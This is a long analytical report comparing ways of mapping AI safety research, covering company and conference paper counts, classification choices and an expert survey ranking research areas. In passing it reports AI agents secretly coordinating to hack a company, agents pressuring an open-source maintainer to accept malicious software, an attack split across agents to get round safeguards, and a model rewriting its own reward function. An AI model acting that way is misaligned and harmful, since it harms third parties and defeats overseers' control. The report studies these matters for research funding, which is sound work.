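- **Multi-agent safety.** When systems from several developers interact badly, it may be hard to say who is responsible, so no single company has a strong reason to prevent it.
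- **Safety by design.** This research would take years to produce a usable system, and the existing way of building AI was still working well commercially.

They expected somewhat more research on honest AI, unlearning, power-seeking and controlling untrusted AIs. Honest systems would be more useful to customers, which gives companies a reason to study honesty, but they might keep their findings private for the same reason.

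This analysis is a set of informed guesses, and several of the incentives could either encourage or discourage research. For example, better interpretability might encourage governments to pass burdensome rules, or it might help a company comply with rules that were coming anyway. Concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies, but Delaney and colleagues left out the beliefs of leaders and staff because they couldn't see how those beliefs would favour one research area over another.

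A LessWrong reader asked why research on controlling untrusted AIs wasn't on the list of lasting gaps, since it had no papers and few obvious benefits for companies. According to the report, nothing about this research conflicted with the companies' interests, and they would probably take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. That may be right, but the list depends heavily on the team's judgement about which weak incentives might grow stronger.

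A more direct method would be to ask the companies' researchers, as McKinnon's team did with conservation specialists. They probably couldn't share unpublished results, but they might be able to say whether a team was working on a topic, which could be enough to stop a funder from duplicating the work.

### How the forecast has held up

No one seems to have repeated the 2024 count for 2025 and 2026, so the forecast can be checked only roughly. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 selected pieces of public work from OpenAI, 14 from Google DeepMind and 21 from Anthropic. These lists show some of what the companies worked on but not how much research they did in each area.

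The forecast looks weakest for model organisms. Delaney and colleagues thought Anthropic might continue this research despite the incentives, because its researchers had pioneered it. But the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" and "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" under OpenAI. Emergent misalignment is when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour tends to behave badly more widely.

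These seem to fit the 2024 definition of model organisms, which included testing safety techniques on demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour, but another coder might put the anti-scheming paper under safety evaluations or honest AI. Either way, fear of bad publicity hasn't stopped OpenAI from publishing papers with "misalignment" and "scheming" in their titles. A funder who relied on the forecast in late 2024 might have paid for research that a company was about to do.

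The forecast has done better on multi-agent safety. In Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are the closest of the four to multi-agent safety, because they come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment instead.

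The reason for expecting a lasting gap has since weakened. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes three prominent cases from the past year. In one, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In another, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious software. In the third, a hacking group split an attack among several AI agents to get around the agents' safeguards. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on this subject and so has an interest in it being seen as important.

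In their 2024 analysis, Delaney and colleagues assumed it would be hard to say who was to blame for a multi-agent failure. In the first two of these cases, all the agents came from one developer, so there was little doubt about whose systems had failed. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to study such failures than Delaney and colleagues assumed.

There is less evidence about safety by design. All three companies still base their main products on deep learning, the method this research would replace, so the original reason for expecting few papers still holds. The large categories also seem to have stayed active. Arb Research's list of Google DeepMind's safety teams includes an interpretability team and an amplified oversight team, which develops ways to help people supervise capable systems.

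### Safety in products people already use

Strauss and colleagues, most of whom work on the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, wanted to know whether researchers study AI systems after release. A chatbot may behave differently when a hospital connects it to patient records or a teenager talks to it every night, and laboratory tests can miss the problems that result.

The team added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies in the 2024 report. It also included six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. It collected papers published between January 2020 and March 2025, mainly from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Because OpenAlex has no Anthropic papers and few from OpenAI, the team added papers from those companies' websites and from Delaney and colleagues' data.

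This produced 9,439 papers on generative AI, which creates text or images. A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy" removed about half of them. A small OpenAI model then read the titles and abstracts of the rest, kept 1,178 as safety and reliability research, or one in eight of the original total, and assigned each to one of eight categories. Most of the companies' safety research fell under alignment or under testing and evaluation. Companies now publish almost nothing on ethics and bias, which covers unfair treatment of people because of their race, sex, income or language.

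The team searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for research on particular uses and harms. It adjusted its counts for authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
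| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

These subjects make up about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

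Strauss and colleagues think companies avoid research that could hurt sales or be used against them in court. The numbers only partly support this. If commercial motives were the main cause, universities should do much better than companies, but their 6% is not much more than the companies' 4%. The team argues that universities can't get the data because only the companies can see how people use their products. It proposes giving approved researchers access to this data, with legal protection for the companies that provide it.

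Accuracy is an exception to the general neglect. It accounts for 1.6% of the companies' papers and 0.8% of the universities'. Companies have an obvious reason to give it more attention, since customers complain about chatbots that make things up.

The nine company papers on medicine have more citations than the universities' 53 (1,239 compared with 880). Citations are a poor measure of how much researchers know, and the data has errors. For example, the dataset contains only an earlier version of an OpenAI paper that has about 13,000 citations. Still, a funder can't assume that companies have contributed less on medicine just because they have written fewer papers.

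The keyword search can miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. The terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could overlook a paper about patients or diagnosis. Any paper that mentions "financial" counts towards finance, and the team classified only 18% of the finance papers as safety or reliability research. Hospitals and medical schools outside the six universities probably also study medical AI, but their papers appear only if a co-author is at one of the chosen institutions.

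Strauss and colleagues also found signs that companies are publishing less. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was slowing its research releases to protect its position, and say it has also shifted towards building products. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't have the same commercial reasons for secrecy. Some of the decline may therefore have another cause, such as a delay before new papers appear in OpenAlex. If companies are withholding more of their research each year, maps of their publications will show more and more false gaps.

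### Why the two teams found different gaps

The two teams studied some of the same papers, but their categories divide the research differently:

| Topic | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with deceptive AI systems | A category with one paper | Part of alignment, one of the companies' two largest categories |
| Deleting personal data from a model | Out of scope | Part of privacy and security |
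| Racial bias in hiring software | Out of scope | Ethics and bias, which companies have mostly left to universities |
| Interactions between AI systems | A category with no papers | A category with very few papers from companies |

Strauss and colleagues put deception, power-seeking and most work on human feedback under alignment. That category contains so many papers that its total wouldn't reveal a shortage of research on model organisms. The 2024 report by Delaney and colleagues wouldn't reveal a shortage of research on bias either, because it had no category for bias. They knew that companies had published papers on deleting personal data, but left them out as less relevant to large-scale risks.

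The two maps can also put the same paper in different categories. In 2024, Anthropic researchers described a model that tried to rewrite its own reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training. Delaney and colleagues discuss this experiment under power-seeking and mention that it overlaps with model organisms. Strauss and colleagues list the paper under sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both teams allowed only one category per paper, whereas 3ie and Campbell let a study appear in several cells. Allowing only one category affects small categories most, because they can look empty when their papers are counted elsewhere.

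These choices follow from different views about which harms matter. Delaney and colleagues were concerned with very large-scale harm, including harm that no AI system has yet caused. If that is the main danger, researchers have to start work before there are victims, and a shortage of experiments on deception is serious even though few people have been hurt. Other classifications make a similar choice. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* puts fairness and societal impact in a final group that its author wanted "to at least mention".

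Strauss and colleagues start from harm that people already report, using lawsuits as a guide to what needs study. These include nearly 30 over copyright and others by families who say a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself. The lawsuits provide some evidence of need from outside the research literature, as weather records did for the climate map. But they cover only harm that has already happened to someone who can sue, so they would give no warning of a new kind of catastrophe. They may also miss people who never learn that a hiring program treated them unfairly.

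Before using either set of gaps, a funder has to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm, and counting more papers wouldn't settle that. A funder who expects AI systems to become much more dangerous within a few years would probably look first at the 2024 list, while one who doubts this, or thinks companies will deal with the danger themselves, would find more to fund in the 2025 list.

Both teams found little company research on multi-agent safety. Because their frameworks are so different, this gap is less likely to result from how the categories were drawn. The two findings aren't fully independent, though, because Strauss and colleagues reused some of the 2024 data. They also searched for papers that mention language models and similar systems, so they would probably have missed Melting Pot, which tests other kinds of agent.

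## Counting safety papers at machine learning conferences

Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling untrusted AIs (often called "control") and only one on model organisms. People outside the companies may have filled both gaps. The large machine learning conferences are one place to look, since they publish peer-reviewed papers from companies, universities and independent groups.

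In 2026, a team classified all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to assign each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety.

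| Year | Safety's share of papers | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The last figure leaves out NeurIPS 2026, which hasn't taken place yet. Including it would probably not change the figure much, because the three conferences accept similar shares of safety papers.

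Safety's share has clearly grown, but the 25-fold increase depends on nine papers in 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the true increase was about twelvefold. It may well have missed some, because researchers described their work in different words before chatbots became common. Authors may also mention safety more often now that the subject is fashionable.

### The 17 subdomains

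The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 labels:

| Subdomain | Usual meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model arrives at its answers | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
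| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems whose work people can't fully check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities such as hacking | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch models in use for signs of bad behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Study whether models mislead the people who oversee them | 34 |
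| Agent foundations | Develop a mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Study laws, standards and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Keep systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predict how AI will develop and plan for it | 8 |
| Model organisms | Build misaligned systems on purpose, to study them | 5 |
| Biorisk | Reduce the danger that AI helps someone cause an epidemic | 3 |
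| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems can be harmed, and what people would owe them | 2 |

Almost half of the papers are on interpretability or alignment training, and about 1% are on the five smallest subdomains combined. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

The team also checked the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them for about 600 papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 that the team could check in 2026. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations with these organisations, which is far too few to explain the fall in the share of papers with links.

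So most of the growth has come from researchers outside the organisations that specialise in safety. A panel recruited from those organisations might not know much of this work, and might be right to ignore some of it. The team didn't rate how much each paper matters for catastrophic risk, because it found that language models judge this badly and that people sometimes disagree about it.

### Research that conferences don't publish

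A count of conference papers leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much of the research on AI safety appears. The three conferences also accept only 20% to 30% of submissions. If reviewers accepted papers on control at the same rate, nine acceptances would imply 30 to 45 submissions. Many of the rejected papers probably remain available as preprints.

Counting only conference papers misses more of the work on some subjects than on others. OpenAI publishes much of its safety work in system cards, the long documents that accompany its new models, which don't go through a conference. A researcher who studies AI law would probably publish in a law journal or a think tank report.

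Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes preprints and forum posts, so it gives a rough idea of what a count of conference papers leaves out. It covers the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025.

| Subject | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Items in the *Shallow review*, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | 22 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 24 (12 on theory, 12 on tools) |
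| Scheming and deception | 34 | 20 (tests only) |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 10 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 6 (tests for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons) |
| AI welfare | 2 | Out of scope |
| All subjects | 2,328 | About 800 |

The review's counts show that the conferences didn't publish all the research that exists, though they can't measure the total because the review is selective and can list an item under more than one heading. The review lists more than twice as many items on control from one year as the conferences accepted in over seven years. Control makes up nearly 3% of the review but 0.4% of the conference papers, so a funder who relied on the conference data would think that almost nobody had worked on it.

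Some of this difference may be temporary. The total for each subdomain covers all years since 2019, which makes new subjects look small beside old ones. Papers on a new subject also take time to get from preprints to conferences.

### How labelling errors affect small cells

Each paper has only one label, so the 17 counts add up to 2,328. If a team trains a model to deceive people and then examines what happens inside it, the team's paper could reasonably go under model organisms, scheming and deception, or interpretability, but it counts toward only one.

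Mistakes also matter more in small cells. Suppose the classifier had mislabelled 2% of the interpretability papers, or 13 papers. Moving those 13 papers would barely change the interpretability count, but if they all belonged under control, that cell would grow from 9 papers to 22.

That is an extreme case. If the 13 papers were spread over the other 16 subdomains, most cells would gain one paper or none. The danger is greater where two subjects are easy to confuse. Research on control often tests a monitor, a program that watches a model its developers don't trust, so a classifier might label a control paper as monitoring. If nine of the 53 papers on monitoring were mislabelled in this way, correcting them would double the count for control.

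One way to test a small cell is to merge it with the subject it most resembles:

| Merged subjects | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control and monitoring | 62 | 2.7% |
| Biorisk and dangerous-capability evaluations | 58 | 2.5% |
| Model organisms and scheming and deception | 39 | 1.7% |

None of the merged categories is nearly empty, but each is less than a tenth the size of interpretability. Confusion between neighbouring labels could therefore explain why control has nine papers rather than thirty, but not why the conferences have published so many fewer papers on control and monitoring combined than on interpretability.

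The classifier could also have made errors in the first step, which separated safety papers from the rest. If one in a thousand of the 53,466 papers it excluded were about safety, it would have missed about 53 safety papers, as many as there are in the monitoring cell. This error seems especially likely for AI welfare, because a model might classify a paper about the moral status of AI under ethics and fairness.

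The team revised its instructions to the model until the classification seemed fair by the team's own criteria. Its write-up gives no figures for recall or precision, so readers can't tell how common either kind of error is. But the team has published its rubric and the model's reasons for every safety paper in searchable form. A funder interested in control research could read the nine papers in an afternoon or two, then search the other subdomains for papers about untrusted models.

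### A much broader definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes data on research in many fields. ETO defines AI safety as research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real-world use. This definition includes bias, fairness and explainability, which the conference team put in other classes. ETO would count a paper on gender bias in hiring software as safety research, but the conference team would not.

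ETO's definition also excludes research agendas, most work on protecting privacy in machine learning, and purely philosophical argument about what fairness means. An article that argues for utilitarian ethics probably wouldn't count, while one on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values probably would.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The estimate covers only articles with English titles and abstracts. ETO identified the articles with a classifier, which sometimes includes irrelevant ones, partly because some of its training labels were wrong. Staff labelled some articles by hand, then the team used rules based on keywords and other clues to label many more. The team accepted a rule if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were relevant.

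*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that ETO has since moved its coverage forward a year. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. ETO's figures for AI as a whole imply about 1.85 million articles, so safety would make up about 3%. In the conference data for the same years, safety's share is 1.9%.

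Some of the increase from 2% to 3% may be due to improvements ETO made between the two editions to its data on authors and its classification of research fields. The share of safety articles with American authors also fell from 30% to 21%, which is a large change when five of the six years overlap. ETO may have changed how it calculates these shares.

These totals don show whether there is a gap in research on control, because ETO doesn't divide them into subjects that narrow. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, listed data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on among the notable clusters. A funder worried about misaligned systems would learn little from the total of 45,000, which includes a large literature on biased software.

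CSET itself has used a narrower definition of AI safety. Its brief on the growth of the field included only technical research and looked at just three parts of it: robustness, interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want it to do. That definition would exclude policy research, even if it dealt directly with dangerous AI.

### A smaller, peer-reviewed collection

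In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) asked whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In November 2023 they searched two research indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords also contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". To catch influential preprints, they also followed citations from 11 well-known papers.

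Removing duplicates left 2,666 papers from the indexes and 117 from the citations. Screening by title and abstract, then by full text, reduced these to 383. To be included, a paper had to state a need for safe AI as part of its motivation and offer something useful beyond one narrow application.

They sorted the papers by the kind of risk, from the most common to the least:

1. Noise and outliers, such as errors in the data.
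2. Lack of monitoring.
3. System misspecification, such as asking for the wrong thing.
4. Lack of control enforcement, including goals that conflict with what people want.
5. Unsafe exploration, when a system does harm while learning by trial and error.
6. Adversarial attacks.
7. Non-stationary distributions, when conditions change after training.
8. Undesirable behaviour, including resistance to correction.

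The few papers that deal directly with existential risk are in the last group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a broad field that continues older work on making technology reliable, and that people who doubt that AI poses an existential risk have a place in it.

The collection supports the claim that much safety research has nothing to do with existential risk, but it is weaker evidence about how researchers divide their effort. A search for "robust" will bring in many papers on noisy data, so this group was likely to come first. The search would have missed papers about deceptive models unless they used one of the search terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge they left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where some communities do much of their thinking about AI safety. Work on existential risk is probably more common there than in journals.

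The categories are also hard to compare with those in the conference data, even when their names are similar. "Lack of monitoring" came second here and includes interpretability and violations of privacy. The conference team's monitoring category is much narrower and has only 53 papers. "Lack of control enforcement" includes training chatbots on human feedback, which the conference team would probably call alignment training. A panel that matched the categories by name could get conflicting impressions of how much monitoring research exists.

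More than 90% of the safety papers in the conference data appeared in 2024 or later, after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had finished searching. Their collection therefore can't show whether researchers are neglecting a subject that has only recently become active.

### Invented titles

For its wider collection, the *Shallow review* team gathered more than 3,000 links and used language models to extract details, remove irrelevant items and suggest categories. The models left out relevant work, so people went through the links again and reclassified them. The team also tried having AI revise the categories to fit the papers, but the results weren't very good. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best.

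Even so, a reader found invented titles in the section on AE Studio, a company that tries out overlooked ideas in AI safety. All three outputs listed there had made-up titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment", although the links led to real work under other names. The section also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a web address that looked like a placeholder. The reader, who called the real papers "our actual outputs", suspected that a language model had invented the titles and wondered how many other sections had the same problem.

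A count of the outputs would still have been correct, because the three links led to real work. But anyone who classified the papers by title would have classified papers that don't exist. The critique would have caused a more serious error in a map with a cell for criticism of AE Studio's approach, because that cell would have contained one item when it should have been empty.

The conference team started from the official lists of accepted papers, so its model couldn't add a paper that didn't exist, though it could still put a real one in the wrong category.

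The error also shows that experts can correct a map. The titles sounded plausible, and it took someone who knew the company's work to notice them. The review's *Methodology* page warns readers that if a paper or researcher is missing, that isn't strong evidence that they don't matter. The same caution applies to the review's small categories.

### Which gaps survive

The evidence of a gap is strongest for multi-agent safety. It accounts for 1.9% of the conference safety papers and about 3% of the items in the *Shallow review*, and both maps of company research show little or nothing on it. These counts used different sources and categories, so no single choice of category boundary is likely to have produced the gap. But some relevant work may be filed under other topics. ETO, for example, puts collaborative and multi-agent systems under autonomy, along with self-driving cars. That topic has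 about 23,000 articles, and a funder should search them before concluding that nobody has studied how AI systems interact.

Control is a small category in every count that includes it. Its cell is nearly empty in the conference data but not once preprints and posts are included, so control is better described as a small, new field than an overlooked one. A new project would need to build on what researchers have already tried in those papers and posts.

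The gap in model organisms depends mostly on how papers are classified. The conference data has only five papers in that category but 34 on scheming and deception, some of which may study models that researchers deliberately trained to deceive. The *Shallow review* also has 17 items on emergent misalignment, many of which could count as work on model organisms.

The other counts provide almost no check on the numbers for biorisk and AI welfare. The *Shallow review* leaves out AI rights and most research on misuse, and ETO's definition covers harm by AI systems but not harm to them. The three papers on biorisk and two on welfare show only that these subjects are rare at machine learning conferences. Finding out whether they are neglected would require searching biology and philosophy journals, government reports and the companies' system cards.

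## An expert ranking of AI safety research set against paper counts

Delaney and colleagues warned that their map of company research couldn't identify good funding opportunities by itself. A funder would also need to know how promising each kind of research is, whether it might do harm, and which institutions are in a good position to do it. A few months after publishing the map, the think tank IAPS asked specialists how promising they considered different kinds of research. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) used their answers to rank 76 areas. The paper counts from companies and conferences cover some of the same areas, so a funder can see where the specialists' ranking doesn't match the number of papers published.

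### How the survey worked

The team listed 105 sub-areas in 20 categories. These covered only technical work on AI models and their immediate surroundings, and left out law, policy and the study of AI's effects on society. Between December 2024 and March 2025 the team invited 515 researchers to rate the sub-areas, and 53 of them, about one in ten, rated at least one. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any sub-area they didn't know well.

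The experts rated each sub-area's importance and tractability by how far they agreed with a statement about it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the sub-area's main problems "and implementing the resulting solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. The survey defined severe harm as "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact". The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra money over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements in addressing this sub-area's underlying challenges".

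O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get what they call a promise score, with a maximum of 25:

promise = mean importance × mean tractability

For example, tests of whether an AI system could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability, which gives a score of 20.22.

The importance question is about solving the whole problem, while the tractability question is about making some progress, so a sub-area can score well on both even if partial progress is worth little. For example, a mathematical proof that covers half of a system may be useless if the danger lies in the other half. The importance scale also measures how strongly people agree that the research would prevent severe harm, rather than how much harm it would prevent. Research that would almost certainly avert an accident with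 200 deaths could therefore outrank research that might save millions of people.

The ranking also depends on the choice of $10 million as the amount to spend. Access control, which limits who can reach the numbers that make up a model, tied for third on importance with a score of 4.75. But respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much (2.75), so it ranks 44th overall. O'Brien and colleagues list it separately as a long-term opportunity, and a government with far more to spend might reasonably put it near the top.

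### The top of the ranking

| Rank | Sub-area | Raters | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 3–4 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with CBRN weapons | 3 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4 | 19.13 |
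| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 16 | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how AI agents behave towards each other | 7 | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems with many agents | 6–7 | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4 | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4 | 18.00 |

These ranks come from the survey's full table of results. The survey's text sometimes gives different ranks; for example, it puts the detection of hidden abilities seventh.

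Six of the top ten sub-areas were each rated by only three or four people. If one of the three who rated CBRN tests had given one point less on each scale, the score would have been 4.33 × 4.00 = 17.33, and the sub-area would have dropped from second to fourteenth. O'Brien and colleagues call their results "directional", which seems fair. The general preference for testing and monitoring has firmer support than any single rank, because nine people rated agent oversight, 16 rated the detection of hidden abilities, and the raters largely agreed in both cases.

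Ranks are also hard to compare across categories, because different people rated them. All six multi-agent sub-areas are in the top 18, but their ratings came only from respondents who had chosen that category, and people who work on a subject tend to think it important. The survey was anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether respondents had favoured their own research. IAPS reports that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, as one would expect of people who had picked the areas themselves.

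The experts didn't always give high marks to research in the categories they chose, though. Ten people who had chosen the category on supervising capable AI systems ranked one of its best-known methods 69th out of 76. The seven who rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which tries to trace how a model's parts produce its answers, disagreed sharply. The published average and variance imply that at least two gave it a 5 and at least one gave it a 1.

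### Ranks beside paper counts

The table below lists six of the survey's areas beside the closest categories in two paper counts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts safety papers at three machine learning conferences, and Delaney and colleagues count those from three companies.

| Area in the survey | Expert rank (of 76) | Closest conference category, 2019–2026 | Closest company category, 2022 to July 2024 |
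|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN tests | 2 | Dangerous-capability evaluations: 55; biorisk: 3 | Safety evaluations: 9 |
| Multi-agent safety (six sub-areas) | 7, 8, 11, 16, 17, 18 | Multi-agent safety: 45 | Multi-agent safety: 0 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | Control: 9 | Controlling untrusted AIs: 0 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | Interpretability: 657 | Mechanistic interpretability: 19 |
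| Robustness to perturbations (small changes to an input that cause errors) | 65 | Adversarial robustness: 298 | Robustness: 10 |
| Learning from AI feedback (one AI system rates another's answers in training) | 69 | Alignment training: 457 | Enhancing human feedback: 31 |

The three areas the experts ranked high correspond to 112 conference papers, compared with 1,412 for the three they ranked low. Much of that contrast depends on the categories, and only some of them match between the ranking and the paper counts. A funder who concludes from the contrast that researchers are mostly working on the wrong things may therefore be mistaken.

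The worst match is for interpretability, which the survey divides into seven sub-areas. Circuit analysis ranks low, but the sub-area that checks whether interpretability methods are valid and useful ranks 13th. The 657 conference papers presumably include many on both. So the low rank for circuit analysis doesn't mean the panel thought interpretability as a whole was over-researched.

Learning from AI feedback has a similar problem. The company category of 31 papers also includes debate between AI systems, which the panel ranked 32nd. The conference team might have put papers on AI feedback under alignment training or under scalable oversight, which has another 164 papers.

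Neither count has a category as narrow as CBRN tests. The 55 conference papers on dangerous capabilities also cover hacking and other abilities, so anywhere from almost none to several dozen could deal with CBRN weapons. Many CBRN tests are reported only in companies' system cards, which neither count includes.

The experts' ranking and the paper counts support each other on multi-agent safety, where the categories also match best, since all three sources have one with roughly that meaning. Delaney and colleagues counted zero papers and admit that this is too low, but the conference count is also small, and the high ranks come from up to seven raters.

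The survey put control in its robustness category, beside defences against perturbations. Four people rated each, probably the same four, since respondents saw a category's sub-areas together. So the difference between 15th and 65th probably doesn't come from comparing different groups of raters, which makes it more informative than most of the gaps in the ranking. But people who worked on control had to choose "Robustness" to find it, and some may not have done so.

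Even where the categories match, respondents may have ranked a subject with many papers low either because they think it matters little or because they think it matters but already has so many researchers that another $10 million would add little. The tractability question was about additional money, so respondents who followed it closely would already have marked down crowded subjects. A funder who marked those subjects down again for having many papers would be counting crowding twice.

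### Telling the emptiest cells apart

The six areas in that table make it look as though experts favour whatever researchers have neglected. The five smallest categories in the company count show that they don't:

| Category | Company papers | Closest areas in the survey and their ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Six sub-areas: 7 to 18 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Control mechanisms: 15 |
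| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Simplified model organisms: 22 |
| Safety by design | 2 | Verifiable architectures: 45; formal verification: 54; embedded agency: 59 |
| Unlearning | 2 | Targeted changes to a model's behaviour, including unlearning: 67 |

These cells have nearly the same paper counts, but the panel's ranks for them run from 7th to 67th. Delaney and colleagues named multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design as the gaps companies were least likely to fill, and the panel's ranks give a funder some reason to start with multi-agent safety. Some of the other ranks also come from more raters than the ranks at the top of the list. Fourteen people rated model organisms, and 11 or 12 rated verifiable architectures and formal verification. Only four or five rated targeted changes to behaviour, so unlearning's low rank is less certain.

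The panel disagreed most about verifiable architectures, which are AI system designs that allow mathematical guarantees. Some respondents must have thought the work important and feasible, while others thought it close to hopeless. Funders may find this disagreement useful, and an average can hide it. A cautious funder might avoid the area, but one that can tolerate failures might see it as a reasonable bet, especially when companies have little reason to pay for it.

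### What the panel didn't score

O'Brien and colleagues left out any sub-area with two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability, which removed 29 of the 105. The excluded sub-areas include all of those in five categories: fairness (six), ethics (five), privacy (five), accountability (four), and the safety of systems other than language models (four). In February 2025 the team invited another 45 researchers in the categories with the fewest responses, but still didn't get enough ratings.

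In the category on tests for particular dangers, three of the four sub-areas rank second, third and fifth. The fourth, tests of whether AI systems can do AI research themselves, had too few ratings to score and is missing from the ranking, so a funder who read only the ranking would have no reason to think of it. The survey report nonetheless says that all the sub-areas in this category ranked in the top 30.

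A map could correct the impression that these subjects are minor or unstudied, because a paper count doesn't depend on who volunteers for a survey. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The three conferences that specialise in ethics and society account for about 1,700 of those papers, or 2.5%. ETO's broader count also found large groups of papers on bias and algorithmic fairness, but Strauss and colleagues found that companies now publish almost nothing on ethics and bias. Unlike the survey, these counts suggest that fairness has a substantial literature but that little of it comes from the companies that build the systems.

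The counts still don't show how the 29 areas would have ranked, and more raters might not help for some of them. Specialists could value fairness research and still rate its importance low because of how the survey defines severe harm. For example, a hiring program that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants causes no deaths and may cost less than $10 billion.

A map could also test the advice IAPS gave after the survey. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, the summary on the institute's website, advises funders to support tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight and work on multi-agent systems, and says these are underfunded relative to the risk. But the survey collected no spending figures. The closest evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured research on anticipating dangerous capabilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented staff.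 A count of grants would be a much better test of whether these areas are underfunded.

The advice on scalable oversight is also odd because no sub-area in the survey's category of that name ranks higher than 32nd. IAPS may have meant monitoring AI agents, which ranks fourth but is in a different category.

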